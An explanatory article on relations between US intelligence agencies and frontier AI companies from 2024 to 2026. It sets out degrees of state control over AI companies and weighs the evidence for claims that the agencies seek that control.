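# Intelligence agencies and frontier AI: claims of a drive for control, and the case for and against state control of AI companies

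## AI companies and the intelligence agencies that deal with them

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models. Governments want to use those models, keep them from rivals, and learn early what they can do. Ties between the companies and the US government have grown much closer since 2024. People inside and outside the industry disagree about where this will lead. Some expect the state, led by its intelligence agencies, to take control of the companies. Some would welcome that, while others consider it one of the main dangers of the technology. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

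### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one when enough better models appear. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* placed two models at the frontier: Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term without defining it. The order does define a narrower class, the "covered frontier model", as one that the director of the National Security Agency has found to pass a classified threshold of hacking ability.

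A frontier AI company is one that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come up repeatedly. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also let the government test their models, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai are trying to catch up.

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Few companies do it because it takes data centers full of specialized chips and a staff that few employers can assemble. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on far less hardware than training took, and can try to remove the safeguards that keep it from helping with crimes such as break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Z.ai publishes the weights of some of its models for anyone to download.

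AI companies have a technology that governments want and mostly do not have. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* as a major customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". "Cannot replicate" may be too strong for a state with the money to buy chips and hire people, but in late 2026 an agency that wants a frontier model still has to get it from a company.

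### The American bodies involved

An intelligence agency is a state body that gathers secret information or breaks and protects codes. US law lists 18 intelligence organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Nine of them belong to the Department of Defense, which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is one of the nine. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks the codes that protect them and secures the government's own most sensitive systems. It also lists "computer network operations" as part of its mission, which in practice includes hacking into foreign networks. The agency therefore benefits from weak encryption abroad while being responsible for strong encryption at home. Its director reports to the secretary of defense, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's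 *Federal Position Descriptions*, and by custom also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for fighting on computer networks.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects and analyzes foreign intelligence, much of it from human sources, and carries out covert action when the president directs it. It belongs to no department, and its director reports to the Director of National Intelligence, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The CIA appears little in the public record of dealings with AI companies. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA several tasks but does not mention the CIA.

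Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to have one official coordinate all 18 organizations and advise the president. The DNI sets priorities for what the agencies collect and directs the spending of the main intelligence budget, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The DNI only helps a defense under secretary draw up the separate military intelligence budget, which was $29.8 billion that year. The NSA's director therefore reports to the secretary of defense but depends on the DNI for priorities and much of the agency's money. In October 2026, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the DNI, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and the president's chief of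 staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026).

The defense department houses the NSA, but it also buys AI for the armed forces, which have their own needs. Their disputes with a supplier are not necessarily the NSA's. The department's dispute with Anthropic, which it declared a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, is one between a customer and a supplier.

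The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, is a civilian body. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and so answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often handed over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI is not fully separate from the intelligence agencies, since its agreements allow testing in classified settings and evaluators from across the government can take part.

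In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name remains in wide use.

The White House stands above all of these and has several offices of its own: the chief of staff, the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director. They do not always get on with the departments. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story by the news site The Information, describes a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the heads of the science and cyber offices. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems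 with the Commerce Department.

"The government" is several bodies that want different things, so a claim that it wants control of AI companies means little without specifying which body. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists shielding American companies from burdensome foreign regulation as part of CAISI's mission, a trade goal that has little to do with codebreaking. The differences became public in the spring of 2026. Axios reported that about two months after the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic, White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models anyway. Officials were also weighing how to vet new models. One option was a formal government review, but some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access and no power to block a release.

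### What intelligence agencies want from frontier models

Most obviously, agencies want to use AI models. Recent models find flaws in software very quickly, and an agency that learns of a flaw before the software's owner does can exploit it to enter a foreign network. Codebreaking depends on mathematics, where progress has also been fast. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI in 2026 that they were advancing faster than expected on problems that bear on encryption. The largest use may prove to be analysis. An agency that intercepts more messages than its staff can read could have a model translate, sort and summarize them.

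Such use has been presidential policy since June 5, 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum aims to speed up AI adoption across the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes its aim to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals". The defense secretary and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could take on new models quickly, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

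Agencies also want to keep rivals from stealing the models. A thief who gets the weights has the product of a training run without paying for it. Employees are targets too, because they know the methods behind the model. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights, by training another model on its answers, which engineers call distillation. Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the NSA told Axios on December 8, 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The agency was responding to unwelcome press reports about its pressure on the companies, so it had reason to emphasize protection. But protection had been part of its job for six months, since Trump directed the NSA's director, the DNI and the secretaries of defense and energy in NSPM-11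 to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service explains that this work could include shared information, joint testing and technical support.

The agencies' remaining interest is foresight. Once a company releases a model, criminals and foreign services may be able to use it, and a foreign company may soon match it. An agency that has examined the model beforehand knows what kinds of attack to expect and can get the most exposed systems repaired first. This is the reasoning behind pre-release access, in which the government uses or tests a model before the public can use it. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary access up to 30 days before a company gives a covered frontier model to other trusted partners. Agencies want foresight about foreign models too, and CAISI has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026.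 They also want to anticipate threats to secrets that are safe today, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once the technology allows.

These interests conflict, even within one agency. Giving models to thousands of government analysts requires speed and wide access, while guarding models against theft requires restricting access, and studying a model before its release takes time. The NSA is responsible both for exploiting software flaws and for getting them fixed, but a flaw that a model discovers is useful for an attack only until someone repairs it. When officials ask to see a model early, it is not clear from the request alone which of these motives they have, or whether they also want a say over the company's decisions.

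### Outline of events, 2024 to 2026

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government will take over the most advanced AI development.
- August 2024: The Commerce Department's testing body announces its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
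- October 2024: President Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, which Trump later replaces with NSPM-11.
- January 2025: Trump, on the first day of a second term, revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.
- March 2026: The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 and, three days later, NSPM-11.
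- By early July 2026: The administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, as the Congressional Research Service records.
- September 2026: The heads of leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- October 2026: Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force.
- December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. News organizations report that AI companies paused such research under NSA pressure, and the NSA denies that it is "slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

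### Three separate questions

People who argue about these events often fail to separate what the agencies want, what they can do, and what would be good. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, under a clause in Executive Order 14409, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but leaves open what they want to do, what other laws allow, and whether licensing would be wise.

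An agency might also want release authority (the power to decide whether, when and to whom a company makes a model available) but have no law that grants it. Or officials might hold such a power and prefer not to use it, because a cooperative company is more useful to them than a resentful one. Whether state control would be good depends partly on who would exercise it, but not on whether an agency wants the power or already has it. A testing center under the commerce secretary and a codebreaking agency under the secretary of defense have different skills and habits of secrecy, and would probably use the same power differently.

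## Degrees of state control, from early access to ownership

State control is a government's power to decide what a company builds, releases or refuses, whoever owns the company. To apply that definition to a particular event, it helps to ask who has the last word on five kinds of decision:

- Training: which models the company builds, when it starts and stops, and how much computing power it spends.
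- Release: when, if ever, a model comes out, and who gets it.
- Use: what customers may do with a model, and which requests it refuses.
- Staff: who may work on the models and who may see them.
- Model weights: where the company stores them, who else gets a copy, and whether it publishes them.

Whoever would win a disagreement holds the decision right. Suppose a company wants to release a model on Monday and officials want it to wait until Friday. If the company waits because officials could have blocked the release, the officials hold release authority, at least in that case. Officials can also gain only part of a decision right. A veto, for example, lets them block a release but not order one.

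Influence is weaker than control because officials can argue or offer money, but the company can still say no. In cooperation, both sides want the same thing, so neither has to overrule the other. Regulation is sometimes a form of control. A rule that every developer must publish a safety plan leaves the release decision with the company, while a licensing rule gives that decision to the licensing office. Ownership is a claim on a company's value and often comes with votes, but a government can own shares without having any say in the company's decisions. It can also have the final say on every release without owning shares.

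### The five degrees

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, predicts that state control in the United States will grow in stages, from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if the government finds those stages inadequate or a crisis occurs. Part ownership, which the essay discusses separately, fits roughly between integration and nationalization.

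Visibility gives the state information it could not get before. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give national defense orders priority and direct industrial resources. Under CAISI's testing agreements, companies share similar information voluntarily, and officials do not block releases, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes. None of the five rights passes to the state at this stage, although a company with a duty to report can no longer keep its results private. Officials do become better placed to intervene later, because they need to know about a model before they can object to it.

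Under conditional permission, the state can refuse a release or allow it on certain terms, such as limits on who may use the model or a ban on publishing its weights. The clearest American case began on June 12, 2026, when the government used export controls, its rules on what foreigners may receive, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from access, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. The order, sent as a single letter, took away Anthropic's final say over release and staff access but did not affect its ownership or its other models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after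 Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

With operational integration, the state can direct work as well as block it. The essay's examples include classified development, secure facilities for selected models and government allocation of computing capacity. Officials gain a say over staff by deciding who gets clearance to work on the classified version. Priority orders would let officials put government work ahead of work for other customers. A company can agree to most of this by contract, so the state's degree of control depends on whether the company could leave.

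A state that owns part of a company gets whatever rights its shares carry. Voting shares give it a say in choosing directors, and a "golden share" gives it a veto over major decisions however small its stake. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated giving US sovereign funds 5% of the leading AI companies. A 5% stake would carry little voting power unless it came with special terms.

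Under full nationalization, the state has all five rights. It could also dismiss the management, end commercial sales or merge rival companies' teams into one project.

The scale ranks stages by how much a government can do, and events don't have to follow that order. Parts of the second and third stages were in place before the first was complete. The June 12 directive came ten days after Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary testing framework, and well before they had finished it. By then, according to reports the essay cites, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

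The essay names four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology, especially if its own developer considers general release unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or release, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models, so that the state demands assured access and the power to override the company.
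- A shock comes from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The essay treats Mythos as an early case of the first trigger, since Anthropic itself withheld the model from the public. The list is plausible, but the essay offers no past case in which such a trigger led the US government to take over a technology company, and "a shock from abroad" could describe many events. The essay forecasts that the companies will come to resemble defense contractors, privately owned but with security-cleared staff, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

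### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke made a similar forecast in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), a response to Aschenbrenner, who expected the government to gather frontier AI research into a single project like the Manhattan Project. Soft nationalization means growing state control over companies that remain privately owned.

Cheng and Katzke start from three premises: that private American companies lead in AI, that advanced AI will affect the balance of power between states, and that the US government treats military and technological superiority as a high priority. They conclude that the government will take more control as its security worries grow, but they doubt that it will take over the companies completely. A takeover would remove the competition that helped put the United States ahead, and companies such as Google and Microsoft are enormous and have built their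 frontier research into the rest of their business. The government can also get most of what it wants in easier ways. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers, including permanent inspectors inside companies, approval of customers, limits on researchers' travel and government-appointed executives. They expect officials to combine these as needed.

They also point out that a government can control a company without owning it. A government worried about hacking and weapons wants a say over certain uses and foreign customers. It has little need for the rest of the business, and buying the company would bring legal and political trouble for little extra control.

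The argument has two weak points. First, the forecast is so broad that it is hard to get wrong. Cheng and Katzke include ordinary government contracts among their levers, but most large industries have contracts, inspections and reporting rules without anyone calling them nationalized. Counting only the levers that shift decision rights from the company to the government would make the forecast easier to test. Second, their reasons against a takeover assume the government would weigh costs in the usual way. Officials who believed that a company was about to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might accept the lawsuits and the damage to competition.

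Events have mostly matched the narrower reading. The government has restricted customers through export controls, tested unreleased models and influenced who received a new model first. The companies are still private and separate. The lack of a central project so far is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, who expected one by 2027 or 2028.

But control has not grown as steadily as Cheng and Katzke predicted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. They also expected that Washington would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. The interventions of June 2026 fit that prediction, since they delayed releases rather than development. The NSA's reported pressure on companies to pause encryption research, which VandeHei likened to "a secret regulatory regime", would be a narrow exception.

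### Five hard cases

People often cite the following arrangements as signs of state control. The table shows which right, if any, has moved in each.

| Arrangement | Right that has moved to the state | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A retired NSA director sits on the company's board | None | The government can appoint or remove the director |
| The company has a large defense contract | At most use, and only the government's own use | The company cannot decline the work or leave |
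| The company gives the government a voluntary 30-day preview | None, though the two sides share the choice of early users | Officials can prolong the wait or punish a refusal |
| Officials make an informal request that the company feels unable to refuse | Whatever the request covers, usually release | The company could refuse at little cost |
| The government holds shares without votes | None | The shares come with a veto or a board seat |

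Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board later that year. A director has one vote and owes a duty to the organization, and a retired general takes no orders from his old agency. He may share the agency's outlook and have contacts there, which would give it influence but not control. Even so, the Cairo Review lists the appointment among the moves that reinforce a Chinese perception of frontier AI as an American strategic weapons project.

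Buyers normally decide how to use what they have bought. Contracts for AI models are unusual because the supplier may prohibit some uses, as Anthropic did with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon objected, the dispute was over who would decide how the government itself used the models. Winning it would not have let officials decide what Anthropic sold to anyone else. A large contract can also give the government influence, because a company that depends on one customer for much of its revenue will find that customer's other requests hard to refuse.

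The 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409 leaves the release decision with the company, but the company and the government jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' privileged access may last, so the developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot easily check how much freedom a developer has in practice.

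Non-voting shares let the state profit from a company's success without giving it any more power over the company's decisions. The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. If it also held non-voting shares in an AI company, that financial interest might lead officials to regulate the company more gently or award it contracts.

### What refusal would cost

An informal request is harder to judge because it can look like cooperation from outside. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary. OpenAI said it sent officials customers' names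 and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The limited release began on June 26, and OpenAI later set the public launch for July 9. A source called the administration's decision a "green light" in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

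One way to decide between these accounts is to ask whether refusing would have left OpenAI worse off than if nobody had asked. A company that would only miss out on a benefit by refusing has received an offer, and it keeps its decision rights. If officials would have made the company worse off for refusing, the request works like an order, especially if the loss would have been large, likely and impossible to undo through a court or an appeal.

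OpenAI had reason to expect a large loss if it refused. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval from government agencies, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. Axios' source said, more mildly, that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, but had agreed because this was the "strongest path to broader availability". It evidently expected a refusal to cause more delay.

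However, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the company also gained some political cover, since the public would find it harder to blame OpenAI alone if something went wrong. On balance, the government probably did have authority over the release for about two weeks. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described a wider "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

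The 30-day preview looks more like an offer. Just Security argues that large companies have their own reasons to join, because they help write the rules and their status as trusted partners protects them from smaller competitors. The essay contrasts this with the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which was formally voluntary for universities but relied on threats to funding and visas. But a developer with large federal contracts risks more by declining the preview than one with none, and the federal government is a significant customer of many AI developers, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

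The consequences of refusal are also hard to observe while everyone complies. A company that expects an order may act before one arrives, leaving a record only of cooperation. Companies may also exaggerate the pressure to customers who are annoyed by a delay, or play it down to stay on good terms with officials. The best evidence would come from a company that turned officials down and released its model anyway. Other companies' cooperation would look voluntary if the government then did nothing, but not if it issued an export control order within days.

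## The claims that intelligence agencies want control, and what would support them

Several prominent people have said that the U.S. government wants control of AI companies, or soon will. Their evidence ranges from arguments about the future to memories of a meeting, and few of them distinguish the intelligence agencies from the rest of the government. The narrower claim to test here is that at least one intelligence agency wants, as a matter of policy, the final say over what a frontier AI company builds, releases or refuses to do.

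### What people have claimed

The best-known forecast is Aschenbrenner's. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicts that the "national security state" will get involved and that there will be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. He bases the forecast on the military value of such systems. He did not allege that any agency was seeking control in 2024, and expected that the government would first have to "wake from its slumber". The forecast could therefore come true even if no agency wanted control when he made it. It is also loosely worded, since a classified program inside one willing company might count as "some form of" project.

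Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known first-hand allegation. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings with Biden administration officials that spring. According to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he said the officials described "full government control" of AI through a few large companies and told him not to bother with startups, because the government would not let them succeed. In December he repeated the account to Bari Weiss of The Free Press, saying officials had told him not to fund AI startups.

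Andreessen attended the meetings he describes, but TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody outside them knew whom he had met or how the others would remember the discussions. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a July 2024 podcast that lists some of the officials his firm had met: Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. None of them ran an intelligence agency. Even if Andreessen's memory is exact, his account is evidence of what some White House or Commerce Department officials wanted, and offers little evidence of what the NSA or the CIA wanted.

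Two people have given accounts that differ from Andreessen's. In Axios' *A chilling, "catastrophic" warning* (2025), Sullivan said that a conversation he had with Andreessen had a very different tone. As Sullivan remembered it, Andreessen urged him to consider the benefits of having the world run on American AI, and Sullivan thought this was a fair point. His account does not rule out that another official, on another day, said what Andreessen reported. Sam Altman's denial was broader. Asked about the alleged plan to protect a few obedient companies, Altman said "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had heard nothing like that in meetings with the administration and other companies.

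All three men had a stake in the matter. OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies, so Altman had reason to deny the plan, although he called the administration ineffective in the same interview. Sullivan was defending his own record. Andreessen's firm had money in several AI startups. He had also endorsed Trump that summer and given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting him, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which disclosed that he was an early investor in the publication. The endorsement is weak evidence about his honesty, because someone who had really heard such a plan might well have changed sides over it, and Andreessen said this was part of his reason.

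Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, later gave a narrower account. In February 2026 he told the newsletter writer AWG, in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, that he had warned a White House official that restricting AI models would amount to outlawing mathematics. According to Horowitz, the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done the same with nuclear physics in the 1940s. This partly supports Andreessen, but it comes from the same firm nearly two years after the meetings, and the official's quoted words only describe what the government could do.

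Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, based his claim on Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board. The day after OpenAI announced the appointment in June 2024, Snowden wrote that there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director, and called the decision a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*). He also wrote that OpenAI had "gone full mask-off" (The Decoder, *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*). He did not say what the one reason was, but given his history, he probably meant surveillance of OpenAI's users. The NSA could get user data, however, without gaining any say over OpenAI's models.

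OpenAI (2024) gave a different reason in its announcement, saying that Nakasone would help it protect its training computers, model weights and customer data. He would start on the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. Senator Mark Warner called the appointment a "huge get" because Nakasone had many other options, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). OpenAI would have said something like this whatever its motive, but the explanation is reasonable, because foreign intelligence services do want the weights and few people know more about how such services work. Snowden offered no evidence that the NSA had asked for the appointment.

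The press reports of 2026 bear more directly on the agencies. In May, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post) described a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. The article, which relied on two anonymous sources, said the plan had set Commerce Department officials against national security aides in what one person called a "knife fight". According to Defense One (2026), the White House had proposed an evaluation center inside the intelligence community. These reports suggest that some officials wanted the agencies to examine new models. It is unclear whether the agencies had asked for the job, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release. VandeHei's December report of a request to pause encryption research is more serious, because it concerns what companies may work on. The NSA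 disputes that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

### The argument from motive and power

Many people who suspect the agencies have no particular document or meeting in mind. They rely on a general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI will decide which countries have the best intelligence.
2. Intelligence agencies seek control of whatever decides that.
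3. They have the means to control AI companies.
4. So they seek control of AI companies.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a blunt version of the claim in March 2026 on The a16z Show, Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. He said that if AI is as powerful as its makers claim, "the people with guns are going to want to have a say". He was talking about the state in general, and having a say is much less than having control.

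Premise 1 is partly true. A good model helps with hacking and analysis, but an agency also needs messages to analyze and chips to run the model. The Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the intelligence agencies were short of advanced chips because they had not set aside enough money for suitable facilities. They mostly ran their classified models on Amazon's cloud. At that point a bigger budget would probably have helped them more than authority over Anthropic or OpenAI.

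The premise is more convincing if we think of advantage as relative. Even a very good model gives the NSA little edge if every foreign service can also buy it, so the agency has a reason to care who else gets the model and when.

Premise 2 is false as a general rule, because an agency will often settle for access if that is enough. The agencies depend on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon still runs its own business. Their history with other technologies is mixed. The NSA tried for decades to limit the spread of strong cryptography, but it mainly wanted records from telephone companies.

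The NSA, too, has asked for access. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a public event in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba was describing the agency's part in a voluntary testing program. A company that gives this kind of access still decides what to build and whom to sell it to.

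Sometimes, though, an agency that at first wants only access will come to want control. Suppose the NSA uses an unreleased model to find a way into a foreign network. Releasing the model would let the network's owner find and fix the same flaw, so the NSA has a reason to want a delay. It would also have a reason to want control if the company could end its access or forbid the uses it cared about most. These are good grounds for suspicion, but they show only that wanting control would make sense. To show that the agency does want it, we would need to see it ask for a delay, exclusive use or the power to overrule the company, and Kosiba's remark contains no such request.

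Some evidence points the other way. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its models, but according to The Inquirer, a new government contract for an AI model left that language out. Officials said the contract would also bar the model's use on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted it to serve as a template for other companies. A government that insisted on the last word about everything would be unlikely to agree to these terms, although they cover only its own use of the model.

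As for premise 3, the NSA has the expertise to judge a frontier model but few powers to command a company. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the June 2026 letter about Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). An NSA official who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade someone like Lutnick or the president. A classified warning that outsiders cannot check might be very persuasive, but the agency would still depend on the judgment of another official, who is also responsible for the economy.

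Thompson's point about guns does not fill this gap, because the US government could use force against any industry yet leaves most of them in private hands.

People who make this argument also tend to treat one official's statement as the policy of a whole agency, although officials speculate, boast and argue with each other. The White House official in Horowitz's story may have been describing a plan or only trying to win an argument about mathematics. Kosiba's words count for more because he is the NSA's second in command and was speaking publicly about its work. Even so, a statement is good evidence of policy only when the agency has put it in a directive, given it staff and money, or acted on it more than once. Andreessen's account has little such support. As TechCrunch noted, the Biden administration's public measures were much milder than what he recalled. Biden's 2023 order, for example,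 did not limit how many companies could build AI.

### Other explanations for the same events

Evidence supports the claim that intelligence agencies want control only if we would be more likely to see that evidence when the claim is true than when it is false. Much of what agencies and companies did between 2024 and 2026 has at least one other explanation.

Cyber defense could explain much of the agencies' behavior. An agency that wanted only to protect American networks would still ask for early access to new models, and it might ask for a delay while hospitals and banks repaired their systems, or ask researchers to stop work on breaking encryption. But it would drop these requests once the repairs were finished, and it would want to warn the public. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning about encryption sooner than the companies expected, which fits a defensive motive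 fairly well. If the agency kept restricting a model after the danger had passed, or held back flaws it could have reported, control or offensive use would be the better explanation.

Another possible motive is preventing theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work on encryption. An agency with this worry would make demands about data centers, staff and the storage of weights. It might also want a company to avoid some research entirely, so that there would be no results to steal. It would have much less reason to care which American hospital or bank could use a finished model on the AI company's own servers.

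Rivalry inside the government may also explain why an agency seeks a bigger role. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three factions in the spring of 2026: the Commerce Department, with its civilian testing program; national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release; and aides who favored the industry. Trump called off an executive order at the last minute, and announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website. Officials may ask for a bigger role mainly to keep another department from getting it, or for the staff and budget that come with it. How the agency used the role would help distinguish these motives from a wish for control. If it tested models and left the companies alone, it probably wanted the role itself rather than control over them.

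The companies also have their own reasons to draw closer to the state. Sources at leading companies told Axios in May 2026 that the companies were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Altman said in July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release, but gave no details (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). In September, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina where Lutnick interviewed him, he called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). All these statements could have come from a company under heavy pressure or from one that found the review useful.

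Lobbying might explain part of Andreessen's story. In 2024 Altman favored safety rules for the most powerful systems that would affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others". An official who repeated that idea to an investor in startups could easily have sounded as if they planned to shield a few companies from competition. But Altman also told Weiss that rules that reduced competition would be "a very bad thing", so this explanation is speculation.

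None of these explanations rules out a wish for control, since officials might think control is the best way to defend networks or stop theft. But evidence that fits these explanations just as well as it fits a wish for control doesn't favor the claim that agencies want control.

### Which kinds of evidence count most

The list below ranks kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a rule of thumb, because a detailed statement from a named witness can be stronger evidence than a vague order.

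1. Signed orders and statutes show what the government actually did or allowed. The reasons they give may not be the real ones.
2. Court records often contain internal documents that a judge forced someone to hand over, and statements by witnesses who risk punishment for lying.
3. Declassified files can be very candid, because their authors did not expect the public to read them. They usually come out decades late, and the agency has a hand in choosing them.
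4. Named testimony lets readers judge the witness's knowledge and interests, and lets other people contradict it.
5. Anonymous reports depend on the reporter's care. Readers cannot tell what the sources wanted or how much they saw.
6. Appointments show that two organizations have contacts, but seldom which of them benefits.
7. Motive alone shows only that an action would make sense.

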